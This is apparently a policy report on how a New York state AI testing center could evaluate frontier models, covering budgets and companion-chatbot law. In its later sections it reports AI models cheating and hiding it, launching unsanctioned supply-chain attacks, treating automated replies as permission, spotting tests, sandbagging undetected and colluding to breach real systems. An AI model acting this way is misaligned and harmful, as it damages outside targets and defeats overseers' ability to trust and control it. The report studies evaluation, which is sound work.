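| Experiments with the most dangerous pathogens | Federal registration, FBI checks on staff and a specialized laboratory | Only with a specialist partner, and a test of an AI model rarely justifies the risk |
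| Making chemical warfare agents | An exception under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows small amounts for purposes such as protective research | No |
| Checking answers against classified weapons information | Security clearances and approved facilities | No; federal agencies would have to do it |

The trial is the most promising item in the table for a university, which already has the laboratories and can recruit students. But Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and a center would need the developer's cooperation to switch off those filters in a closed model.

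Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for leaving testing to federal agencies. The United States classifies much of the relevant information, so a professor without a security clearance often couldn't tell whether a model's answer was correct. A center could still report that a model had answered a question it should have refused, and send the answer to CAISI.

### Why a center may have to withhold results

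Publishing a full account of a dangerous-capability test can be dangerous. If a model produces a working method for making a toxin, anyone who reads the transcript will have the method. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who can examine a developer's safety filters may learn how to bypass them, and a leak would help attackers. Publishing test questions is less dangerous but may make them less useful for testing later models.

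The paper on the novice trial gives its design, success rates and statistical methods, which shows how much a center can still publish. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorized publication. Two funders each had a seat on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. A state center would do better to keep anyone with a stake in the result off such a board, even if their technical advice is useful.

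Secrecy creates legal problems for a university. US export controls generally exempt research intended for open publication. A center that agrees to keep its results secret may lose that exemption and need federal licenses before some foreign students can join the work. Binghamton is also subject to New York's open-records law, which lets agencies withhold records whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. That exception would probably cover a toxin recipe but not an embarrassing success rate.

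The center should decide before a test who can withhold results and on what grounds. Otherwise, a developer or a nervous official could cite security to hide a bad score. The center could normally publish the model version, the type of task, the number of attempts and the success rate, and show the hazardous details only to vetted reviewers.

### Measuring automated AI research from outside

Automated AI research means using models to improve models, for example by writing training code and running experiments. If models do more of this work, their abilities may improve too quickly for outside testers to keep up. In a typical test, testers give an agent a research problem and some computing power, then compare its result with those of human experts.

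METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a leading example, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, which 61 experts tried in 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours for each problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as people. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The 2024 agents quickly found early improvements but gained less than people from extra time.

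Academic groups have tested narrower skills. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), from Princeton University, measures whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers by running the original code. The best agent initially completed 21% of the hardest tasks, but by the end of 2025 a newer model had nearly solved the benchmark.

Software tasks also provide indirect evidence, because AI research involves a great deal of programming. UK AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of task that leading models complete with 80% reliability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. But this trend doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good research question or recognize a misleading result.

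A high score also doesn't show that a model saves researchers time. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools date from early 2025, and the result may well be different now. A university could repeat the experiment with its own AI researchers and current models, without any company's permission.

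### Why outsiders can't reproduce developers' figures

Developers also publish figures on how much of their own research they have automated. Suppose a company reports that its model made 70% of its code changes. Out of ten changes, the model may have made seven that would each have taken an engineer one hour, while engineers made three that took nine hours each. Measured by hours of human work, the model's share is about 21%. Both figures are correct, but the company has more reason to publicize the higher one.

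An outsider would need the company's code, task records and definitions to check either figure. Repeating the work would also require the model that did it, which may be unreleased, and perhaps thousands of the company's chips. Even a confirmed rise in the share of work done by a model may not mean faster research, because engineers may spend the time they save correcting the model's mistakes.

METR could estimate the pace of improvement at Anthropic because the company gave it internal data. A state center without such an arrangement can test what released models can do on research problems, but it can't estimate how much those models speed up a particular company's work.

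With a developer's cooperation, the center could get a better figure than the share of code. It could have the developer randomly assign some research tasks to be done without AI help, then compare them with the other tasks on time taken and quality of results. The developer would have to accept slower work on the tasks done without AI and let the center see the records.

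## Testing behavior, safeguards and harms to residents

A model that can break into a computer network won't necessarily do so without being asked. Behavior evaluations measure how often it does, and how often it deceives people or ignores instructions.

In the bookkeeping job, a model that opens the forbidden payroll folder may be disregarding the rule, or it may have lost track of the rule after reading it 200 steps earlier. Testers can tell these apart by running several versions of the job. One version could repeat the rule just before the model might open the folder, and another could give it permission to do so. To test for deception, testers can ask the model afterward which files it opened and compare its answer with the log.

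They need the log because the model's own account may be wrong. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the institute counts as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

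### An attack nobody asked for

UK AISI based its next behavior test partly on an accident during one of its routine hacking evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people use) against real targets. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that misconfigurations had made the task appear to agents to have no permitted solution, although it had one. The institute accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behavior.

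Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) simulated that predicament in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They had a model write 100 scenarios, each describing a difficult hacking exercise with a list of permitted targets. Most opened with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, generated all tool output and all replies from outsiders, so the model under test could not reach any real system.

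The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Other models graded the records, and people checked that the grades matched the researchers' judgment.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never completed one, though the researchers tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

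These figures don't show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke the behavior. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49. Much of the problem was therefore ambiguity, which an operator can fix by adding a sentence. But at the lower rate, 1,000 similar runs would still produce about 80 unauthorized actions.

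In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. An automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgment, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that no human had written the reply. Many test harnesses send such a message by default, so a center should check whether its own harness sends one that a model could mistake for approval.

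OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more favorable, describing Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that OpenAI's training may have suppressed particular bad behaviors without fixing their cause. That may be right, but the two results could also differ because Astra behaves better than Sol on ordinary programming work and worse when it is stuck on a hacking problem.

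Neither result covers OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security, UK AISI's December report on that model measured its hacking ability but not whether it would attack without authorization.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort a behavior score in either direction. A model may behave unusually well if it suspects someone is watching, or attack more freely if it thinks nothing around it is real. Souly and colleagues believe the second effect could explain some of Astra's behavior. In some runs, Astra wrote that the software maintainers were real people. In others, it found genuine errors in the simulation or claimed errors that reviewers could not confirm.

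Evaluators usually detect test awareness by reading a model's chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose chains of thought have included such remarks. This method gives only a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

Testers can also measure a model's ability to recognize tests directly, by showing it a mixture of test records and real ones and asking which is which. If it sorts 80% correctly, when guessing would get 50%, the tests are easy to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined both whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. They also tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Testers can also remove suspected clues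 that a scenario is a test and see whether the model's behavior changes.

It is hard to remove every clue from a test environment. In April 2026, UK AISI described running an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

The rate of evaluation awareness varies with the scenario and with what counts as recognition, so there is no single current figure. The LessWrong critique gives a partial one, reporting that Astra recognized UK AISI's replies as automated 27% of the time. Reading a model's reasoning may also reveal less in future. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When researchers told Astra to perform badly on purpose without getting caught, it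 could stay undetected.

Suppose a model recognizes 60% of test runs as tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 5% of the others. The test will show a misbehavior rate of 2%, although the rate in real use would be 5%. If the model recognizes every run, the test will show no misbehavior. A center should therefore report how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and how the model behaved in the remaining runs, although a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

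IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* raises the related concern that developers have used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that tested them. A center can avoid this by using one company's model to help test another's, as UK AISI did.

### Whether good behavior rules out a hidden aim

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavior test, however careful, can show that a model has no hidden aims. A model that conceals an aim throughout a test leaves the same record as one that never had it. They think behavior tests can show that a capability exists or set bounds on how biased a model is. But they object to using them to show that something inside the model is absent, which they say laws such as California's SB 53 implicitly require.

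How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends on how often a model with a hidden aim would fail it, which a center rarely knows. Suppose a center initially sees a 10% chance that a model has such an aim, and that a model without one always passes. If a model with a hidden aim would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it would always pass, the chance stays at 10% no matter how many tests the center runs.

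Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI differs from aircraft and medical devices, for which regulators already accept probabilistic evidence. They say engineers know much more about how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products operate in. An AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

Another approach is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations. One tool is the probe, a simple statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate, if only 10 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, a probe would raise about 100 false alarms while catching nearly all of the 10. The result also came from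 scenarios that researchers had built and labeled, and a real hidden aim might produce a different pattern.

Critics of interpretability say the methods are too immature, and that an elegant internal explanation can be as misleading as good behavior. Seth and Sankarapu call the second point the strongest objection to their proposal. In response, they would require three kinds of evidence together: a probe, an experiment that disables the relevant parts of the model, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum thresholds in advance, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence fell short. They think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiment are feasible now on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but that collecting all three kinds of evidence is not yet feasible on the largest models. NYCAIRR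 plans to study how models work inside, and it could try these methods on open-weight models without asking any developer.

A different approach is to limit the harm a model can do, whatever its aims. Greg Morrisett wants to apply formal methods to sandboxes, and a proof about a sandbox holds whether or not the model inside it is scheming. Such a proof would not stop a model from giving a user subtly bad advice. Seth and Sankarapu reply that these controls don't satisfy a law that requires information about the model itself. That is fair, but for a state agency deciding whether to give an agent access to its payroll, a proven barrier is more useful than an uncertain account of the agent's motives.

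They also say they would change their minds if, for example, testers routinely caught hidden aims before release, over two or three years, without looking inside the models.

### What outsiders can learn about safeguards

A center with only a public account can test a product by sending requests it should refuse and counting how many get a harmful answer. It can repeat the test in Spanish or Chinese, check whether published jailbreaks still work, and rerun the same requests after each update. It should also include harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, because otherwise a product that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

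A success rate per attempt can overstate how well a model withstands repeated attacks. OpenAI reports that its models' resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in one set of tests. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 attempts at the old rate and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but software can make 330 attempts quickly, and an attacker who learns from failures would need fewer. OpenAI accounts for repeated attacks in its tests of longer conversations by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attack in a series.

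An outsider usually can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked the answer. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a filter stops 90% of the rest, 99% are blocked. A model that refuses nothing, with a filter that catches 99%, gives the same result. The second product is much more fragile, because nothing else blocks dangerous requests if the filter fails. To tell the two products apart, a center needs the developer to switch each safeguard on and off separately and to agree not to close the center's accounts during the test.

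Cooperation also gets problems fixed. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's experts understand how the system worked. They later found two security flaws in the released product that at first seemed useless to an attacker, and only further analysis showed they were serious. A tester with only a week and a public account might have stopped before discovering this.

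Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that every system UK AISI had tested by December 2025 had some weakness in its safeguards. But over several generations of models, the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked on almost any request had grown from minutes to hours. A center can also report how long its testers spent, for example that two specialists found no bypass in 40 hours. If it does find a bypass, it should tell the developer before publishing.

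### New York's rules for companion chatbots

A center studying consumer harms can test AI companions, which are products designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, against New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025. *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*, from Governor Kathy Hochul's office, explains that at the start of a session and every three hours after that, operators must tell users they are not talking to a human. They must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law, 2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect such statements and refer the user to a crisis service, so one missed message would not necessarily break the law.

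Article 48, which Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and goes much further. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that a company may not offer to minors. They include claiming to be human, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, and producing content that promotes self-harm. The law covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation. It exempts business tools, as well as customer service and similar bots that cannot go beyond their purpose. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

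Many children could be affected. A survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

### Testing a companion chatbot

To test whether a popular chatbot complies, NYCAIRR could have a language model play a 14-year-old who is lonely, or worried about her weight, and chat with the product for an hour. It shouldn't use real children, because the test tries to provoke harmful replies. Fixed scripts make products easier to compare, but a simulated user can respond to what the chatbot says. Teachers or adolescent counselors should read a sample of the conversations to check that the simulated user writes like a teenager, because the test would be worthless otherwise.

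The center would also have to vary what the account reveals about age:

| Account | What Article 48 requires | What the banned features would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives an age of 14 | The company must withhold the features | The company ignores an age it already has |
| The user gives no age | The company must first establish that the user is not a minor | The company skipped the age check |
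| The user ticks a box saying "over 18" | The same; a user's word cannot establish adulthood | The company relied on the box |
| An adult has passed a proper age check | Nothing; the features are legal | No violation, but proof that the test can detect the features |

The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, so it is harder to say whether it covers a user who mentions eighth grade halfway through a conversation. While the bill was pending, the Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that this standard conflicts with the duty to check everyone's age.

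The law doesn't apply when the user is physically outside New York, so the center should run the test from within the state, not from a cloud server elsewhere. A simulated 14-year-old is also not a minor, so a company might argue that it broke no rule by flattering the software or the adult researcher running it. The second and third accounts in the table avoid part of that problem, because the company must check the age of any user in New York before offering the features.

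Compliance with some rules is easy to check. A program can detect whether the chatbot told the user at the start of a session, and again within three hours, that they were talking to an AI. To test the suicide protocol, the center would count how often the chatbot refers a user in danger to a crisis line, and how often it does so unnecessarily, such as when a user says that homework is killing her.

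"Flattery or sycophancy" is much harder to grade because the law doesn't define it. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". It's unclear, for example, whether "Great question!" counts as flattery. The center could make the test more objective by submitting the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise. It should vary the wording of the request, since UK AISI has found that phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is.

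Two people should grade a sample of replies independently. Suppose they read 200 replies, both flag 20 as flattery, and both clear 150. The first grader flags another 20 on her own and the second another 10. They agree on 85%, which sounds good, but most replies are plainly harmless and they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The graders flag 20% and 15% of the replies, so pₑ is 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.71, and kappa is about 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chatbot's flattery rate is 25% if one grader's flag is enough and 10% if both must agree. A center that published only one of these rates would hide a disagreement about what the law means.

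With thousands of replies, a model would have to do most of the grading, and small errors matter when violations are rare. Suppose the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. If 2% of replies are violations, it will flag 6.7%. The center can correct this by measuring both error rates on replies that people have graded. It then subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and divides by 0.85, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

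The graders should record what the chatbot did and leave the legal conclusion to the attorney general, who accepts referrals from the public and can write rules to enforce the law. If graders agreed closely on secrecy but not on flattery, she would know that flattery most needs a definition.

### Privacy and public services

Article 48 also bars a chatbot from using details about a minor's health or private life that it learned in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. A tester can mention an unusual injury, come back the next day and see whether the chatbot brings it up. The tester can also use a second account that never mentioned the injury to check whether the chatbot might have guessed it.

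The same method works for a government chatbot. Testers can fill a copy of a benefits system with 200 invented claimants, give each a unique detail, and then ask the chatbot about each claimant from someone else's account. Any unique detail that appears in an answer is a leak, so graders don't have to make a judgment call.

Testing accuracy takes more judgment, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If a chatbot wrongly tells an eligible person not to apply for unemployment benefits, she may never discover the error. If it wrongly tells an ineligible person to apply, a caseworker will probably catch the mistake. A center should report the two kinds of mistake separately for each language. A chatbot that is right 94% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time in English and 85% in Spanish if one user in ten writes in Spanish. Maryland's laboratory is well placed to do this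 work.

### Where a state center has the advantage

National institutes are far ahead of state centers on tests like the one on Astra. UK AISI could read the model's full reasoning and run it without its cyber safeguards. NYCAIRR can do neither with a closed model unless the developer agrees. National bodies also work on consumer issues. UK AISI has published RealityTest, which measures in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, and a method for assessing how reliable AI graders are. A state center would do better to use these than to develop its own.

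The center's advantage is in testing products against the rules that protect local residents. Most of this work requires only public accounts, Article 48 applies where the center is located, and an attorney general with real penalties available may act on its findings. The center could also fill gaps in developers' own tests. The under-18 tests in OpenAI's system card cover six areas, including self-harm and emotional reliance, but none specifically addresses flattery or the reuse of personal details.

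NYCAIRR may not use this advantage. Hochul told CBS News that she wanted to be able to tell a parent she was doing everything she could to protect their child, but the state doesn't plan to recruit from child psychology or social work. The center would need people from such fields to write believable teenage personas for its tests and to judge the models' replies.

It could also test the main chatbots in December 2026, before Article 48 takes effect on 1 January, and again afterwards, using matching accounts in New Jersey for comparison. This could show whether companies had changed their products and whether they had done so only for New Yorkers.

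## Staff, computing, money and secure test environments

A center needs people to write and grade its tests, computers to run them, and a sealed environment for dangerous tests. New York has announced $55 million for its center, NYCAIRR, but no yearly budget. The yearly budget matters more than the total because most of a testing laboratory's costs recur.

### What New York has promised

Donors led by Tom Secunda gave $30 million, which SUNY calls "seed funding". The other $25 million is a "research capital investment" from SUNY. Capital money normally pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. Some of SUNY's research capital comes from state borrowing. In *Allocation of Certain Bonded Capital Dollars for Research* (King, 2026), SUNY's chancellor asked its trustees to distribute $100 million of bonded money for research. If the center's $25 million is also bonded money, it will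 probably have to be spent on long-lasting assets, such as laboratories and machines.

The $25 million is easy to count twice because two sources describe the same money differently. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes a Politico report that credits it to both SUNY and New York State, while Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (2026) attributes the full $55 million to Secunda and New York. Separately, *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* mentions state operating and capital support but gives no amounts.

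| Source | Amount | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Donors led by Secunda | $30 million, once | Possibly salaries; no spending schedule announced |
| SUNY | $25 million, once | Buildings and equipment |
| New York State | No amount announced | Operating costs and capital |
| Empire AI | Computing time, with no announced share | Running open-weight models |

If the center spent the gift evenly over ten years, it would have $3 million a year, enough for 15 people at $200,000 each, including benefits and overheads. If it invested the money and spent 4% a year, it would have $1.2 million, enough for six. Substantial state operating support could pay for a much larger staff. For comparison, SUNY's 2026–27 allocations include $5.8 million for the whole Binghamton campus, which also has other income.

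### How this compares with other testers

The established testers also started with one-off sums. Britain put £100 million into the task force that became UK AISI in 2023. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the American institute that became CAISI. METR got about $17 million that year through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. None of these figures is a current annual budget. Comparing them with New York's $55 million would make New York's testing look better funded than it is, because NYCAIRR must also pay for basic research, medical applications and training, and almost half of its money is capital funding.

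The work these bodies put into a single project may be a better guide. UK AISI needed five months and outside help to build the Zero Energy cyber range. METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone. If NYCAIRR had 15 full-time staff, placing six at one developer would take 40% of them.

### Two ways to pay for computing

A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and a center testing it pays for the tokens the model reads and writes. Owning a supercomputer doesn't reduce that bill. The center still needs ordinary computers for the software that runs the tests and for any systems the model is supposed to attack, but these are much cheaper than the machines that run the model.

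To test an open-weight model, the center has to supply or rent the machines that run it. Memory is often the main constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, needs about 1,000 gigabytes for the parameters alone, plus more to process the task. The center would need several of the specialized chips called GPUs, connected to work as one machine.

NYCAIRR is relying on Empire AI, the computing partnership that New York's research institutions share. Binghamton is not building a data center, according to its student newspaper, Pipe Dream.

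### What Empire AI has

Empire AI is a separate nonprofit corporation, and its money does not belong to NYCAIRR. Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) gives the original plan for more than $400 million in funding: a $250 million state capital grant, $25 million from SUNY over ten years, and over $125 million from member institutions and private partners. The total has since passed $500 million. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* reports about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private money.

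Two systems are running at the University at Buffalo. Columbia University's *Empire AI* describes the older one, Alpha, as 24 machines with eight Nvidia GPUs each, or 192 in all. The newer one, Beta, has 288 of Nvidia's later Blackwell GPUs, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. Beta cost $40 million and went online in August 2026. SUNY says it has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training models and 40 times its capacity for inference, which means running models already trained. The increase in inference capacity matters more to the center because testing is mostly inference.

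A much larger system, Gamma, is still to come. EIN Presswire's *Expanding Access to Academic Research*, a copy of the governor's August announcement, gave the completion date for Gamma's building as the end of 2027. When Hochul broke ground on 19 November, the date had moved to early 2028. Frontier models may have changed several times by then, so the center has to plan around Alpha and Beta.

### Who gets time on it

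Empire AI measures computing time in service units, priced at $0.50 each. An hour on one Alpha GPU uses one unit, and an hour on one Beta GPU uses two. Together the systems supply 6.3 million units a year. Each institution gets 700,000, enough to run 40 Beta GPUs all year.

SUNY counts as a single institution under these rules, although four of its campuses have access: Albany, Binghamton, Buffalo and Stony Brook. If they split SUNY's allocation equally, Binghamton could run ten Beta GPUs around the clock, which NYCAIRR would share with everyone else on campus. Scientists at Columbia or Cornell could apply through their own universities, which is an advantage of a statewide network. But Columbia's approved projects can initially request only 2,000 units each, enough to run four Beta GPUs for about ten days.

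The process for getting computing time is slow compared with the pace of model releases. The University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Cluster Information* describes a yearly call for proposals that drew far more applications than the systems could support. The current round of service units ends in June 2027. Faculty can request time outside the yearly cycle, subject to review and available capacity. The guidance mentions no share reserved for NYCAIRR.

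Even an approved project may have to wait for computing time. Arias explains in *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* that Alpha gives priority to institutions that have used less than their share, and that no institution can occupy more than 96 GPUs at once. These rules are sensible for sharing a research computer but suit a testing center less well, because it may need very little computing for two months and then a great deal in the week a new model comes out. A faster queue is available, but it uses twice as many units.

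The trillion-parameter model needs two of Alpha's older machines, which have 640 gigabytes of GPU memory each. If each run of a test occupies both machines for an hour, it uses 16 units, or $8. A test with 2,000 runs would cost only $16,000, but it would use 32,000 units, 16 times Columbia's initial limit for a project. At the 96-GPU ceiling, the test would take two weeks if nobody else at SUNY were using Alpha. A well-designed setup would handle several runs at once on the same machines and finish sooner.

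NYCAIRR's main computing problem is therefore likely to be scheduling. The state could solve much of it by reserving a block of computing time for urgent tests and letting other projects use that time when the center doesn't need it.

### What shouldn't run on a shared computer

For now, the center cannot use Empire AI for work involving an unreleased model's weights, confidential filings under the RAISE Act, or answers about making a toxin. Harrison, in *Terms and conditions of use of Empire AI resources* (July 2025), limits the systems to non-confidential data and acknowledges that they do not meet federal requirements for controlled unclassified information. Columbia University still warns that the systems are not certified for sensitive data, though part of Beta is expected to comply by early 2027.

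Empire AI's terms also allow it to publish each project's title and abstract, which could reveal a confidential test before it starts. Only people at member institutions can normally have accounts, so an outside auditor couldn't log in to repeat a result. Empire AI keeps no backups, and it deletes files on its temporary storage after 30 days without use. The center would have to copy its test records elsewhere promptly so that others could check its scores later.

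The $25 million in capital could pay for a small secure system. Beta cost about $139,000 per GPU, including storage and other equipment. At that price, 16 GPUs would cost about $2.2 million, less than a tenth of SUNY's contribution. The system would also need a locked room, its own network and someone to maintain it. The capital money would probably not pay that person's salary.

### What one test might cost

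Suppose the center builds a test with 200 tasks and runs a closed model ten times on each. In each run the model reads 2 million tokens and writes 0.2 million. The developer charges $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The center also wants a human baseline, so it pays three people $100 an hour to spend four hours on each task.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2,000 runs × 2 million × $4 per million | $16,000 |
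| Tokens written | 2,000 runs × 0.2 million × $20 per million | $8,000 |
| **Computing total** | | **$24,000** |
| Human baseline | 200 tasks × 3 people × 4 hours × $100 | **$240,000** |

These prices and quantities are assumptions, not quotes from a developer. Under them, staff cost ten times as much as computing, so a center that budgets only for computing would leave out most of the expense. The table also excludes the cost of writing the 200 tasks, which would add $800,000 if each took one specialist 40 hours at the same rate.

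The center pays for the baseline once, though, and for computing every time it tests a model. After ten models, it would have spent as much on computing as on the baseline. More thorough testing also uses more tokens. If the center tried two harnesses, each with the model's safeguards on and off, it would need four sets of runs and spend $96,000 on a single model.

Long agent tasks can make the runs cost more than the four-hour baseline sooner. The example assumes $12 a run, but a median run of Zero Energy cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, the 2,000 runs would cost $336,000. They would cost more than the baseline at any price above $120 a run.

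But harder tasks take people longer too. Three experts spending about 20 hours each on UK AISI's The Last Ones would cost $6,000 at the example's rate. Ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $850, so the center would have to test seven such models before computing cost more than the experts. Computing becomes the larger cost mainly when a center runs the same long tasks on many models or has no human baseline to pay for.

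A center could save the most money by sharing tasks and baselines with other laboratories, because each new laboratory could then skip the expensive work of developing its own. But a private task is more likely to leak into a model's training data when more people have it.

### Who would do the work

The center would need a full-time engineer to keep its test harness working through every software update. It would also need security specialists, a statistician, people who can write tasks, and someone to manage agreements with developers and outside laboratories. A professor who contributes one day a week can help choose what to measure or judge whether a biology task is realistic.

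Suppose it starts with 12 such people at $200,000 each, for $2.4 million a year. If its only operating money were the gift spread over ten years, it would have $600,000 a year left. That would buy two new tests like the one in the example, with human baselines, or 25 repeats of an existing test on new models. The 12 staff would have to write any tasks themselves, because there would be no money left to pay others to do it. Such a center could be useful, but it could not cover cyberattacks, biology, deception, companion chatbots and state benefits systems all at once.

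Filling the posts may be harder than funding them, because AI companies want the same people. If a company offers an engineer $500,000 and the university can pay $200,000, the university has to offer something else, such as freedom to publish, students to work with, and a job that does not depend on a company's next funding round. Some people will also prefer to test a company's models without owning its shares. These benefits will probably appeal more to researchers who want an academic career than to engineers who don't.

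The center could hire engineers on staff contracts instead of waiting for faculty searches, and take people on leave from industry or national institutes. It should also give academic credit for testing work. A young scientist who spends a year maintaining a widely used test may have no paper to show for it, and a tenure committee may overlook the work.

At the launch, interim co-director Jeannette Wing told Politico that "this state is committing resources to really light this up". Permanently funded salaries would be the most convincing evidence of that commitment, because a good engineer is unlikely to leave a secure job for a two-year post funded by a gift.

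### Does a state laboratory add expertise or just move it?

If NYCAIRR hired five experienced evaluators from CAISI, the United States would have no more evaluators, and CAISI might have to drop a test that only it could run. New York would then have paid to weaken the national body whose results it most wants. The risk would grow if California, Illinois and other states each opened a laboratory and competed for the same few dozen people.

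The argument for a state center is that it can draw on people the national bodies would not have hired. More than 80 scientists are due to contribute from posts they already hold, and many would not move to Washington or London. A university also trains students, some of whom may later work for CAISI or UK AISI. Training takes years, so a new center probably draws on a fixed supply of experienced testers at first, though it can increase that supply over time.

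The center's choice of what to test matters as much. Its few skilled staff are more useful testing local products and public systems than rebuilding what national bodies already have. The center can often use general-purpose software that others have built. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its program for running evaluations, and a center that adopted it could have its engineers work on evaluation tasks instead of the software that runs them.

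Some duplication is worth paying for, because readers have better reason to believe a result when two laboratories run the same test independently and get the same answer. The center should deliberately repeat tests for a few important results, but avoid repeating work simply because it didn't know another laboratory had done it.

### When models under test reached real systems

Hacking tests need especially careful staffing because an AI agent can do real damage during one. Several did in 2026.

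In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

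At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as far back as April. Irregular, the specialist security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra, also ran tests in which models reached real systems. UK AISI's accident, the supply-chain attack by Mythos 5, involved 122 runs.

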